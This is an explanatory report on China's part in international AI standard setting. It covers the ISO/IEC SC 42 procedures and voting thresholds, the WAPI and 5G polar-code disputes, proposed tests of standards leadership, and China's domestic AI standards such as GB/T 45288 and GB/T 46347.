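# China's role in international AI standards and in Western AI safety discussions

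## AI standards and the bodies that write them

International artificial intelligence (AI) standards are technical documents in which experts from many countries agree on common terms, methods and requirements for AI systems. The main committee that writes them first met in Beijing in April 2018, and China has sought a larger part in such work since. In July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai. Western governments began a separate series of meetings about the dangers of advanced AI, with different institutions and rules from those for standards. China does more safety work at home than its presence at those meetings suggests.

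### Standards, laws, tests and policies

A standard is a published technical document that sets common terms, methods or requirements. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a contract makes it binding. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an example from AI. It sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses, from assigning responsibility to assessing risk, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation does so. A company that ignores it breaks no rule. (It may lose a customer who wanted to see the certificate, which is often how a voluntary standard bites.)

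A regulation is a rule that a public authority can enforce. Trade law has a narrower term, "technical regulation", for a mandatory rule about a product's characteristics or production methods. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a regulation in the general sense. It puts duties on companies that supply high-risk AI systems, and authorities can fine those that neglect them.

In a safety test, evaluators examine a particular system and report what they find. In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published joint results from testing a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, which can also change it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, first published in 2024, names levels of AI capability at which the company intends to add protections.

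The four often depend on each other. For example, a legislator can leave the technical details to a standard, and a tester can use a method that a standard sets out.

### Who writes them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology, publish most of the formal international standards relevant to this report. Both are based in Geneva, and their members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the Standardization Administration of China. ISO and the IEC share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 covers artificial intelligence.

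JTC 1 members agreed to set up SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The committee first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, and the ISO and IEC boards finished ratifying the decision that May. ANSI runs the secretariat, which administers the committee. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the process, that the secretariat was "hotly contested".

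SC 42 has grown since 2018, when Ding and colleagues counted 19 countries with full membership. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 "P-members", which are national bodies obliged to vote and take part, and 26 observers. More than a third of the participating bodies come from developing countries. Over 800 experts work on the committee's projects, and at the time of the plan it had published 40 documents and had 61 in progress. Their subjects include terminology, data quality, bias, explainability, the reporting of AI incidents and AI in health care.

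Several other bodies write AI standards too:

- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments. It grew out of telegraph and telephone regulation and issues technical standards under the name "Recommendations". A foreign or communications ministry can carry a position there directly, whereas in ISO and IEC it has to work through the national standards body.
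- In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are the regional counterparts of ISO and IEC, and JTC 21 is their joint committee for AI. Much of its work is meant to support the AI Act, since a company that follows a European standard cited under that law gains a presumption of compliance. SC 42 cooperates with JTC 21 under the Vienna Agreement, a pact for sharing drafting work between the international and European levels, and in October 2022 it formed a group to look for JTC 21 projects that the two could develop together.
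- IEEE, a professional association of engineers, is best known outside the field for the standards behind Wi-Fi. It has its own AI and ethics standards, and engineers and companies can join its projects without going through a national delegation.

The overlap between these bodies is deliberate. ISO lists ITU, IEEE, the European Commission, the OECD and the World Trade Organization among SC 42's "category A" liaisons. These organisations can send experts to the drafting groups and propose new standards, but they cannot vote.

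### From proposal to publication

The latest edition of *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure for developing an International Standard. In a letter of May 2026, ISO (2026) told members that the edition would apply from 5 October 2026 and replace the separate supplement that JTC 1 had used. The procedure is now as follows.

1. A national body, or another authorised proposer, submits a new work item proposal. It nominates a project leader, who will steer the document, and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. P-members then vote, normally over twelve weeks. The project starts if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and, in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those approving also nominate experts to work on it.
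2. Experts in a working group turn the outline into a working draft. They take part in a personal capacity, and both the project leader and the convenor (the person who runs the group) have to set national positions aside.
3. The secretariat sends a committee draft to members for comment, for at least eight weeks. There is normally no vote at this point. The chair judges whether the P-members have reached consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. Objectors have a right to a hearing but no veto.
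4. An enquiry draft goes to every national body for a twelve-week vote, including bodies that do not sit on SC 42 at all.
5. A final draft goes to the same electorate for six weeks, and nobody may make further technical changes. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical change.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard within another six weeks.

At their default lengths, the votes and the comment period take 38 weeks in total, not counting drafting and debate. A project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months is cancelled automatically, though one for an International Standard can get a single extension of up to twelve months. Preliminary ideas lapse if they do not become formal proposals within 24 months.

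Each country has one vote, so Ireland's counts as much as China's. An enquiry draft or a final draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

Suppose thirty P-members vote and nobody else does, with 21 in favour and 9 against. The share in favour is

$$\frac{21}{30} = 70\%,$$

which clears two-thirds comfortably. The negative share is

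$$\frac{9}{30} = 30\%,$$

which is over a quarter, so the draft fails.

The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments, which can reverse the result. If two of the nine objectors had given no technical reason, the tally would have been 21 to 7. The draft would then have passed, because exactly a quarter of the 28 votes would have been negative.

When only P-members vote, the limit on negative votes is always the harder condition, since it requires 75% approval. The two-thirds condition can decide the result when other national bodies also vote. If P-members split 12 to 8 in favor and 20 other national bodies all vote yes, only 8 of the 40 votes are negative, but the draft fails because just 60% of the P-members approve it.

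SC 42 had 49 P-members in 2025. If all of them and no one else voted, thirteen negative votes backed by good arguments would be enough to stop a standard. After a defeat at this stage, the committee can revise the draft and try again, send it back a stage, cancel the project, or publish a lesser kind of document instead.

Two of these lesser kinds come up often in AI. A Technical Specification suits a subject that is still developing, or a text that could not win approval as a full standard. It may contain requirements, and competing specifications on the same subject can coexist as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. Publication requires approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, with no separate limit on negative votes, so the 21 to 9 vote that defeated the standard would have been enough to approve a specification. SC 42's joint group on functional safety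 (whether equipment that relies on AI fails safely) is writing its ISO/IEC TS 22440 series as Technical Specifications, and tentatively plans to discuss converting the series to a full standard later.

A Technical Report provides information and may not contain requirements or recommendations. Publishing one takes only a simple majority of the P-members voting. ISO/IEC TR 24030, a collection of more than 185 uses of AI, is an example. When a company or ministry announces that it has led "an international AI standard", the document may be an International Standard, a Technical Specification or a Technical Report. The letters TS or TR in its number identify the last two.

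### Why governments care

Trade law gives international standards some of their influence. Article 2.4 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty that binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), requires governments to base any technical regulations they need on relevant international standards that exist or are about to be completed. Governments may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as national security, health or safety. Following the standard gives a government some legal protection, because the treaty presumes that the resulting regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A text drafted in an SC 42 working group can therefore become the starting point for rules in countries that sent nobody to the meetings.

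The rule's reach into AI is less clear than people who invoke it sometimes suggest, because the WTO agreement covers trade in goods. It clearly matters for AI inside a car or a medical scanner, but probably much less for a chatbot supplied as an online service. The agreement also doesn't list approved standards bodies. WTO members have agreed on six principles for judging whether a standard is international, including openness, transparency and consensus, but there is still room to argue about whose documents qualify.

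Complying with a standard also costs some companies more than others. A company whose product already matches the agreed text has little to change, while a competitor may have to spend time and money redesigning its product, rewriting the documentation and running new tests. If a large buyer or a regulator insists on the standard, the competitor may also lose access to the market until it complies. Companies therefore have a reason to send their own engineers to the drafting, and governments have a reason to help them.

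Patent royalties are the motive most often cited in comparisons with telecommunications. Ding and colleagues explain that standards for 5G mobile networks incorporate patented inventions, whose owners collect royalties from other companies that build the equipment. ISO and IEC permit patented technology in a standard if the holder declares that it is willing to license it worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The 5G comparison only partly applies to AI, because much of SC 42's output concerns vocabulary, management and risk assessment. A definition of "bias", for example, contains little that anyone could patent. The royalty motive should be stronger for standards in areas such as model compression or data formats.

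Governments also want the status that comes with writing standards. Ding and colleagues describe a long-held concern in China that its representatives were absent when others set the rules of the global internet, and a determination not to let that happen again with AI. They quote a Chinese business saying that ranks companies in three tiers, with those that set standards at the top, those that develop technology below them, and those that only make products at the bottom.

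### The Western-led AI safety forums

"Western-led AI safety forums" are several linked efforts to deal with the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and systems of the day). They consist of the summits that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a network of AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks), and the voluntary company commitments and international scientific report that grew out of the summits. They are called "Western-led" because of who started them, though South Korea and India have also hosted summits and China has taken part in some meetings.

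People in these forums are mostly trying to find out what advanced models can do, how badly things could go wrong, and what governments and companies will promise to do about it. They produce declarations, test results and pledges. A standards committee has a more exact task. It must agree on wording that an auditor in one country and a manufacturer in another will read the same way, then get it through the ballots described above. A government can be good at one of these and nearly absent from the other. Voting in SC 42 gives a country no say over which models a safety institute examines, and signing a summit declaration does not change any standard.

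Standards work and AI safety work overlap in testing. Suppose two institutes test the same model's ability to break into computer systems, and one allows it ten attempts and a set of software tools while the other allows one attempt and no tools. Their results will differ. To compare results, the institutes need an agreed method, and standards committees write such methods.

SC 42 is developing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, jointly with the committee for software engineering. Judging by the titles in ISO/IEC JTC 1's plan, the series seems to be more about general software testing than about the dangerous capabilities that worry safety institutes. The schedule is also slow. The plan gives a 36-month horizon for the introductory part and for a part on machine-learning systems that do not keep learning, and it lists testing of systems that keep learning under "5 years+".

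## What leadership in standard setting involves

A country can sit on hundreds of standards committees and still see other countries' drafts become the standard. This report therefore divides the question of whether China leads in AI standards into six narrower ones, set out below as tests. The tests are the report's own and have no official standing. They come from two earlier Chinese campaigns in wireless technology, one that failed and one that partly succeeded.

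### WAPI, 2001–2006

WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure) was a Chinese method for checking who was joining a wireless network and encrypting what they sent. Early Wi-Fi had serious security flaws, and in August 2001 China's Ministry of Information Industry set up a group to write something better. The group, which included Huawei, Lenovo and the computer maker Founder, had a first version by the end of 2002. In *WAPI*, Gao (2008) judged it more secure than the methods that mainstream Wi-Fi equipment used at the time.

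China published WAPI as a national standard in May 2003. From 1 December, nobody in China was to make, import or sell wireless networking equipment that did not comply with it. The encryption algorithm was a state secret, and the government licensed it to eleven Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer had to sign a production agreement with one of these companies, quite possibly a competitor.

Foreign companies asked for more time, and Beijing gave them until 1 June 2004, which they used to organise opposition. The chairman of the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that promotes Wi-Fi, threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China. Broadcom, then the largest maker of Wi-Fi chips, feared having to disclose its designs. Intel announced in April that it had no plans to sell chips supporting WAPI, and a Chinese ministry official confirmed to Gao that the royalties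 sought from Intel had been more than it would accept. IEEE was more conciliatory and offered to build WAPI into 802.11i, the Wi-Fi security standard it was then writing.

The American government joined in that March, when three cabinet-level officials wrote to China's vice premiers. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), a presentation for an American industry lobby, reproduced part of the letter. The officials objected that no other country imposed a particular encryption standard on ordinary consumers, and that forcing foreign firms to hand technology to Chinese partners appeared to breach China's WTO commitments.

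China might have held out if its own companies could have supplied the market, but they could not have replaced the foreign suppliers if those had left in June. Founder was the only applicant to report that its WAPI products had passed certification, and two ministry officials conceded that its access points were too expensive to produce and did not work with existing Wi-Fi.

Beijing gave way on 21 April 2004, at a meeting of the two governments' joint trade commission. According to USTR, the American trade negotiator's office, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take the matter to international standards bodies. Gao adds that Washington offered in return to ease some restrictions on high-technology exports and to support China's wish for "market economy status" in the WTO.

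China applied to ISO and IEC that July. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese experts due to attend a session in Orlando in November 2004. The organisers of a special meeting in Frankfurt in February 2005 took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out.

WAPI did eventually get its vote. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), went out under the fast-track procedure, which sends a finished text to the national bodies without the usual committee drafting. Voting ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006, alongside a vote on 802.11i. IT World Canada reported 8 votes for WAPI and 17 against, while 802.11i won by 24 to 3. WAPI's share was

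$$\frac{8}{25} = 32\%,$$

less than half of the two-thirds that ISO and IEC require. (InformationWeek gave WAPI 22% and its rival 86%. Those figures don't match the vote counts, but they describe an equally heavy defeat.)

In comments on their ballots, some national bodies objected that WAPI's developers had worked behind closed doors and kept parts of the technology secret, including security algorithms, and that it seemed incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. An IEEE working group also complained that WAPI's supporters had declined to give working devices to companies outside China. IEEE was the competitor, so its complaint deserves some caution, but national bodies also raised the concern about secrecy.

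The Chinese side blamed the lobbying. In a statement reproduced in *ISO Says "No" to WAPI, China is Not Amused*, its standards group accused IEEE of deception and misinformation, and China filed an appeal alleging a conspiracy (Redmond Channel Partner, *China Accuses U.S. Group of 'Conspiracy' in Wireless Standards Battle*, 2006). The complaint had some basis, since some ISO members said they too had noticed intense lobbying, and the visa refusals had kept Chinese experts out of a meeting where they were supposed to explain their design. But the vote wasn't close. Under the present thresholds, eleven of the seventeen opponents would have had to change sides for WAPI to pass. China also walked out of the appeal meeting, held in the Czech Republic in June 2006 (Grimes, *More WiFi*, 2006).

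China controlled the secret algorithm, the list of companies allowed to use it, and access to a very large market. It lacked chips, affordable products and allies in the international vote. The mandate collapsed under trade pressure because China had no substitute for foreign equipment. The international bid failed because laptops already had Wi-Fi and few other countries would vote for a security method they could not inspect.

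Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, in *Strategic technology competition revisited* (2025), attribute WAPI's failure to timing. They argue that a government can influence which standard wins while several are still competing, but Wi-Fi was already pulling ahead by the time China intervened. Timing explains much of the outcome, but not quite why China ended up with so little, since IEEE had offered in 2003 to absorb WAPI into its own standard. A more open design or an earlier compromise might have put Chinese technology in every Wi-Fi device. Instead, WAPI remains compulsory in places such as Chinese government departments.

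### Polar codes, 2016

Radio noise corrupts some of the bits that a phone receives. A channel code adds extra bits in a known pattern, which the receiver uses to detect and repair errors. The phone and the base station have to use the same code, so a mobile standard must specify one.

3GPP, a partnership of regional telecommunications standards organisations, makes this choice. Companies send their own engineers to its meetings and normally decide by consensus, so there is no national ballot like the one WAPI lost. In 2016 they had to choose codes for 5G's ordinary fast data service, called enhanced mobile broadband (eMBB). The candidates were turbo codes, which 4G used; low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which were already in some Wi-Fi equipment; and polar codes. Polar codes were the newest. Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Ankara, had published them in 2009, and Huawei became their best-known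 industrial backer.

The competition was over two channels. The data channel carries what the user sends or receives, in blocks that can be very long. The control channel carries short instructions, such as when a phone should transmit.

The group's chairman had written in his notes, quoted in 3GPP's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), that the group would choose a code for the data channel in Lisbon in October. He also asked companies for any missing details, particularly on LDPC. In Lisbon, Huawei and more than twenty other organisations proposed polar codes for the data channel. Many of them were Chinese, but Deutsche Telekom, the Canadian operator Telus and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek also signed the proposal.

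Another group, including Ericsson, Orange, LG and Sony, argued that polar codes carried significant risk. Its paper, 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), relied on observations that the meeting had already agreed: polar codes could be built, but no commercial product used them yet, and there were doubts about how much chip area and energy a fast enough decoder would need. The paper also recorded concerns about flexible LDPC codes, which were eventually chosen.

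Polar codes and LDPC were close on some measures. A Chinese blog post about Huawei's proposal, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, reproduces figures that the companies had submitted. Huawei claimed that a polar decoder could finish within 16 microseconds at every block length, and Qualcomm claimed the same for LDPC. For a small block of 80 bits, Huawei claimed 1.7 microseconds, even with a decoder that tracked more candidate answers. These are the backers' own figures, copied secondhand, but they are consistent with the decision to use polar codes for the channel that carries short messages.

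The settlement came in November, in Reno, Nevada. A commenter on 3G4G's *5G New Radio NR Architecture Options* (2016), writing as a participant, described it as LDPC for data and polar codes for control, in both directions. By then three companies had presented working polar implementations, two of them on custom chips. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by analysts who attended the meetings, called the outcome "an agreement of sorts", which suggests that bargaining played a part alongside the engineering, though it is hard to tell from outside how large a part.

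Huawei ran a serious research effort on polar codes and had allies well beyond China. But the codes had no record of commercial use, so opponents could argue that they were risky, and Huawei could not force their adoption. Because no 5G phones were in use yet, rivals could accept the Chinese-backed codes for one channel without abandoning products they had already sold. This compromise also put polar decoding into 5G equipment made by Huawei's competitors.

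### Six tests

The two episodes suggest asking the following about any country that claims to lead.

1. Do other members accept its proposals? WAPI lost its ballot, and polar codes won one channel out of two. What matters here is the rate of success, so a count of proposals submitted isn't enough.
2. Do its experts write the text that gets published? Chinese engineers wrote all of WAPI, but the ISO ballot went to somebody else's document. Drafting has to survive the votes before it counts.
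3. Do its nationals hold the committee offices? The organisers in Frankfurt could take WAPI off an agenda, and the 3GPP chairman's notes set a date for the decision and said where more work was needed. Office holders are meant to be neutral, so this is mostly influence over timing and procedure.
4. Do others adopt the result? WAPI was a valid national standard from 2003, yet most wireless users in China had no need of it. An ISO number would not by itself have changed that.
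5. Does it own technology that others must connect to? Wi-Fi's backers were in this position in 2004, and anyone selling an incompatible access point had to persuade customers to replace their laptops. Huawei gained a small share of the same advantage in 5G, though it had not invented polar codes and could not claim every patent on them.
6. For safety standards, can it produce test evidence that outsiders trust? Neither case concerned AI safety. But WAPI asked foreigners to rely on a security method while hiding its algorithm, whereas the backers of polar codes brought hardware results to a room full of competitors. A regulator who relies on another country's test of an AI model has the same difficulty, since it has to believe a result that it did not produce.

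A country or company can lead in one part of standard setting without leading in the others. A country might run many committees whose standards nobody uses. A company might get its format adopted around the world without attending any committee meetings, or earn patent royalties from a standard whose text a competitor drafted.

### The dispute over China's standards power

Arguments that China is becoming the standard setter often begin with numbers. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, made a version of this argument in 2025 about standards in general. As of March that year, China took part in 778 ISO technical committees, more than any other country, compared with 721 for Germany and 562 for the United States. It held 90 secretariats. Clingendael ranks that second to Germany's 134, but its own table lists 92 for the United States, which would make China third. In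 2019, Chinese companies submitted 830 technical specifications on wired communications to the ITU, more than the next three countries combined.

The secretariat figures are directly relevant to the third test, while the other figures measure only participation. Clingendael itself warns that sitting on a committee does not guarantee influence. It also reports complaints from practitioners that the number of Chinese submissions slows the work down.

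Chinese officials have reasons to seek high participation counts. Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study for the American standards agency NIST, reproduces the 22 measures that China's standards administration asks its experts to report, including chairs held, votes cast, meetings attended and standards translated. Only three concern the use of Chinese standards abroad, and none counts failed proposals. Local governments also pay for participation. In March 2022, Beijing's Chaoyang District offered up to 30,000 yuan to any organisation that took part in writing an international standard.

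Clingendael argues that China can gain influence over international standards through agreements with individual governments, whether or not it holds committee seats. China signs these agreements mainly with developing countries that lack the capacity to write their own standards, and had 90 of them with 52 countries and regions by September 2019. As these partners build with Chinese specifications, they gain a reason to support them in international bodies, where each partner has a vote. Clingendael expects China to change the existing system gradually in this way, without needing to replace it.

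If this works, it would help China with both acceptance and adoption. However, the evidence given for it is again a count, this time of signed documents. An agreement to cooperate on standards does not show that a ministry bought anything different or that its delegates changed their vote. Clingendael does report, based on accounts from European and other practitioners, that China sometimes persuades others to vote with it. These accounts are suggestive but hard to check.

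Under SC 42's voting rules, China could use such allies to block a standard much more easily than to pass one. If only the committee's 49 P-members voted, China would need 36 others on its side to pass a contested standard but only 12 to stop one. This fits a 2024 argument by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that China might be able to block AI standards based on democratic norms without being able to write its own values into them. Such blocking power matters to the other members, but it meets none of the six tests.

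Lowy also concluded that China does not dominate these organisations, and that there was "limited evidence to date of undue influence". The evidence is limited partly because there is little evidence about anyone's influence. ISO does not publish the nationality of the people who write or edit its standards, as Exovera points out, so an outsider can't apply the second test to ISO with any precision.

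Exovera's study is still useful here because Exovera might have had reason to find more Chinese influence than it did. It belongs to an American defence contractor, and Congress had ordered the study out of concern about China. Yet it reported that most of the experts and other participants it covered thought the rules of ISO and IEC strong enough to stop any one country from gaining outsized influence across the board. They made an exception for the ITU's standards arm, where Exovera found that China had steered roadmaps, terminology and reference architectures, the documents on which later standards build. This is better evidence of Chinese influence than the 830 submissions because it concerns content as well as volume.

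China's influence looks weaker when measured by how often its proposals are accepted. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin cite research finding that Chinese proposals are much less likely than others to succeed in bodies such as 3GPP, partly because of their quality. They also note that China produced 61% of the world's AI patents in 2022 but trailed the United States in patent citations. The evidence on proposals comes from telecommunications and may not carry over to AI, since Huawei's record in 5G shows how much results can vary by subject. But it measures results, unlike the counts of committee seats.

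The same article gives a mixed answer on adoption and ownership of technology. Western bans on Chinese products have made it harder for Chinese firms to establish formats through sales, and the article describes a continuing weakness in basic AI research. It also argues that Washington's retreat from international rules has given China an opening, especially in developing countries and through open-source software. Open-weight models have since made the open-source route look more important.

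Writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs in 2024, Zhu doubted that the committees would keep their authority. He expected national rivalry to fragment AI standards, and he expected new frameworks, including some between Washington and Beijing, to displace ISO and IEC. China would then have a bigger role than it has today. If he is right, holding committee posts and winning ballots would matter much less, and countries would compete instead over whose standards are adopted and whose technology others have to use.

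His examples don't establish that standard setting is fragmenting. He points to the first American–Chinese government dialogue on AI, held in Geneva, and to the declaration signed at Bletchley Park. Neither produced a technical standard or a procedure for writing one. SC 42, meanwhile, has more than doubled its full membership since 2018. Fragmentation could still happen if countries attend the same meetings and then require different things at home, but membership figures would not reveal whether they do.

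*Shaping AI's Future?* (Cheng and Zeng, 2023) is more doubtful that China can get what it wants. It traces China's interest in AI rules to a wider change in foreign policy, from Deng Xiaoping's advice to keep a low profile to Xi Jinping's call to lead the reform of global governance. AI attracted Chinese strategists because the institutions to govern it had not yet been built, unlike the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. But the paper concludes that geopolitical rivalry and the liberal democratic values behind many of the new initiatives leave China "limited room" to lead. It gives the example of personal data, where Chinese law puts interests defined by the state ahead of individual rights and European law does not.

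This argument concerns AI governance broadly and doesn't measure what happens inside a standards committee. It is most useful for explaining adoption. A European regulator has much more reason to care who decided what counts as harmful output than who drafted a definition of machine learning. Values could obstruct trust in tests for the same reason. A laboratory may run a test well and still fail to persuade a foreign government that it asked the right questions, or that it would have been free to publish a bad result. The arguments above offer little evidence on that point, and counting more secretariats won't provide it.

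## How China writes AI standards at home

WAPI was a Chinese national standard before China took it to ISO and IEC, and most of China's AI standards also start as domestic standards. The state directs this work closely. Ministries decide which subjects need standards, a state institute runs the main committees, and Chinese companies do much of the drafting.

### Who decides and who drafts

The State Council, China's cabinet, sets the general direction. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The standards committees choose projects that serve such goals.

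The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees standardisation. It includes the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which approves national standards and represents the country in ISO. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issues many of the standards for particular industries. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes rules on AI services, and standards then fill in the details. Government bodies often act together on standards. Eighteen of them, including the police ministry and the central bank, signed the general standardisation plan for 2024–2025, SAMR's *贯彻实施《国家标准化发展纲要》行动计划（2024—2025年）* (2024).

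National standards carry one of three codes. GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a voluntary one, and GB/Z a document for technical guidance only. Below them are sector standards, which apply to one industry, and association standards, which industry groups publish themselves.

Two committees write most of China's AI standards. SAC/SC 42 is the Chinese counterpart of the international SC 42 and writes general AI standards. TC260, the national cybersecurity committee, writes most of those on safety and security. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the secretariats of both, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). A note to the English edition of CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021) describes the institute as a think tank subordinate to MIIT.

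Officials also hold senior posts in the committees. SAC/SC 42 belongs to a larger committee for information technology, TC28, which got new leaders in May 2026. SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026) names an MIIT vice minister as chair, a SAC director-general as vice chair and a CESI vice president as secretary-general. (SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, is a project that the European Commission, the EFTA secretariat and the European standards bodies pay for. It attends Chinese committee meetings and reports on them in English.)

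Working groups draft the standards. SAC/SC 42 had 14 groups at the end of 2023 and 27 by July 2025, when SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) also counted 62 expert members and 602 enterprise members. Ten of the twelve groups added in 2024 deal with uses of AI in particular industries. TC260 draws on a similar mix of state bodies and companies. Its draft guide to the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), lists 22 drafting organisations, all Chinese, including CESI, the data centres of several ministries, two state-owned banks, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Xiaomi.

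### How a voluntary standard gains force

Few Chinese standards are mandatory. SAMR approved a batch of 338 national standards in the summer of 2026, and only 15 of them were mandatory, according to Yicai's *市场监管总局批准发布一批重要国家标准* (2026). One of the 15 covers the safety of automated driving systems.

A voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid when it supplies the details a regulation leaves out. In July 2023 the CAC and other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, which require lawful training data, among other things. The measures don't specify how to check a training set, so TC260 published a technical document on security requirements in 2024 and extended it the next year into a voluntary national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. A company could try to comply another way, but it would have to persuade the regulator that its method was good enough.

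The authorities went further on labelling AI-generated content by making the standard itself compulsory. According to SESEC's *China’s AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025), the CAC and three other agencies issued labelling rules in March 2025, and the mandatory standard supporting them, GB 45438-2025, took effect that September. TC260 also published practice guides on putting hidden labels in text, image, audio and video files.

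A committee can also publish a GB/Z, let companies try it out, and later convert it to a GB/T or even a GB. SAMR plans to make the identity-code part of its new standards for AI agents mandatory in this way, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026).

SAC has said that its grading standards for smart devices will help the government carry out its industrial support policies. If a subsidy ever depends on a device's grade, manufacturers will follow the standard even if the law doesn't require it.

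### The 2024 targets

The main plan for this work is the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which MIIT issued with the CAC, SAC and the state planning agency. It sorts AI standards into seven areas, which run from basic terminology through chips, models, products and industrial uses to safety and governance. By 2026 China was to write more than 50 new national and sector standards and take part in at least 20 international ones. More than 1,000 companies were to help promote and apply standards.

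China has very probably met the domestic target. SAC said in June 2026 that the country had published over 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025 (TMTPost, *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*, 2026; Yicai, *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*, 2026). Sector standards and national standards from late 2024 also count, and fewer than ten of those would be enough to reach the target.

The international target was easier to meet because it required only participation. In November 2026 SAMR claimed that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 concern general subjects such as data governance, and 49 concern applications such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total is probably too high, because the announcement doesn't separate published standards from drafts and some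 of the 49 may be only partly about AI. But it could shrink by nearly three-quarters and still exceed the target of 20. The target for companies is harder to judge, because committee membership figures don't show who promotes or uses a standard.

China has meanwhile been adding to its plans. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) gives the size of the national AI portfolio at two dates:

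| | National standards | Sector standards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 83 | 197 | 280 |
| December 2025 | 136 | 208 | 344 |
| Increase | 53 | 11 | 64 |

The national part grew by 64% in about six months and the sector part by 6%. But the 344 standards are those the committees have identified for the system, and many had not yet been written. The July figures are also unclear, because SESEC's report from that month lists 83 national and 53 sector standards as "published", while its December report lists the same 83 national standards, with 197 sector ones, as the planned framework.

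The latest broad count is from August 2026. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) quotes an MIIT vice minister, Xin Guobin, for the figure in its title, without dividing it into national and sector standards. If he meant published standards, the total rose from 136 to almost 200 in thirteen months. He may have been counting something else. Either way, his figure doesn't mean that the portfolio of 344 has shrunk.

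### GB/T 45288, for large models

The three published parts of GB/T 45288 set out how to describe and assess large models, the kind behind chatbots. Part 1 gives general requirements. Part 2 covers evaluation metrics and testing methods. Part 3 covers how to assess the maturity of the services a supplier builds around its models, so a company with a strong model could still score badly on this part.

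SAC/SC 42's working group on models and algorithms wrote the three parts. Work was under way by December 2023 under the earlier title "pre-trained models", and SESEC's July 2025 report lists all three parts as published. Its December report gives the publication date as 29 December 2025, which must be a mistake. The group said the series dealt with inconsistent terms, incomplete metrics and the difficulty of measuring service quality. Further parts on computer vision, multimodal models, code and speech are in preparation.

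Siemens was the only foreign company involved in Parts 1 and 2, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not help write China's first national method for evaluating products like theirs. They do not offer their chatbots in mainland China and had little reason to send engineers to help write a test for that market, so their absence does not necessarily mean that China excluded them.

The committee also designed the series to support Chinese law, specifically the 2023 measures on generative AI and the earlier rules on "deep synthesis", which cover deepfakes and other synthetic media. CESI describes the series as a common benchmark for checking that a model's performance, safety and service comply with Chinese laws and regulations. Other countries could easily use some parts of it, such as a test of how accurately a model answers questions, but a foreign regulator would have much less use for a test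 of whether those answers are lawful in China.

### GB/T 46347, for risk management

ISO/IEC 23894, which SC 42 published in 2023, gives organisations guidance on managing the risks of AI. A country can adopt an international standard unchanged or with modifications that it identifies and explains. China's GB/T 46347-2025, published in October 2025, does not adopt ISO/IEC 23894 in either way.

The Chinese standard draws on the guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 to describe the risk management process. It adds its own assessment model, with graded levels of risk, a list of risk elements, and requirements for the capabilities an organisation needs to manage risk. It also sets out a quantitative method for assigning an AI product to one of the levels. The standard is meant for developers, users and outside assessors.

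SAC/SC 42 could have built on a 2022 Chinese association standard with the same title, but its secretariat thought that standard too limited and decided to start again, according to SESEC's *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

A company that already follows ISO/IEC 23894 should save some work because the process is familiar. But it can't assume that it meets the Chinese standard, which also requires evidence for a grade that isn't part of the international guidance.

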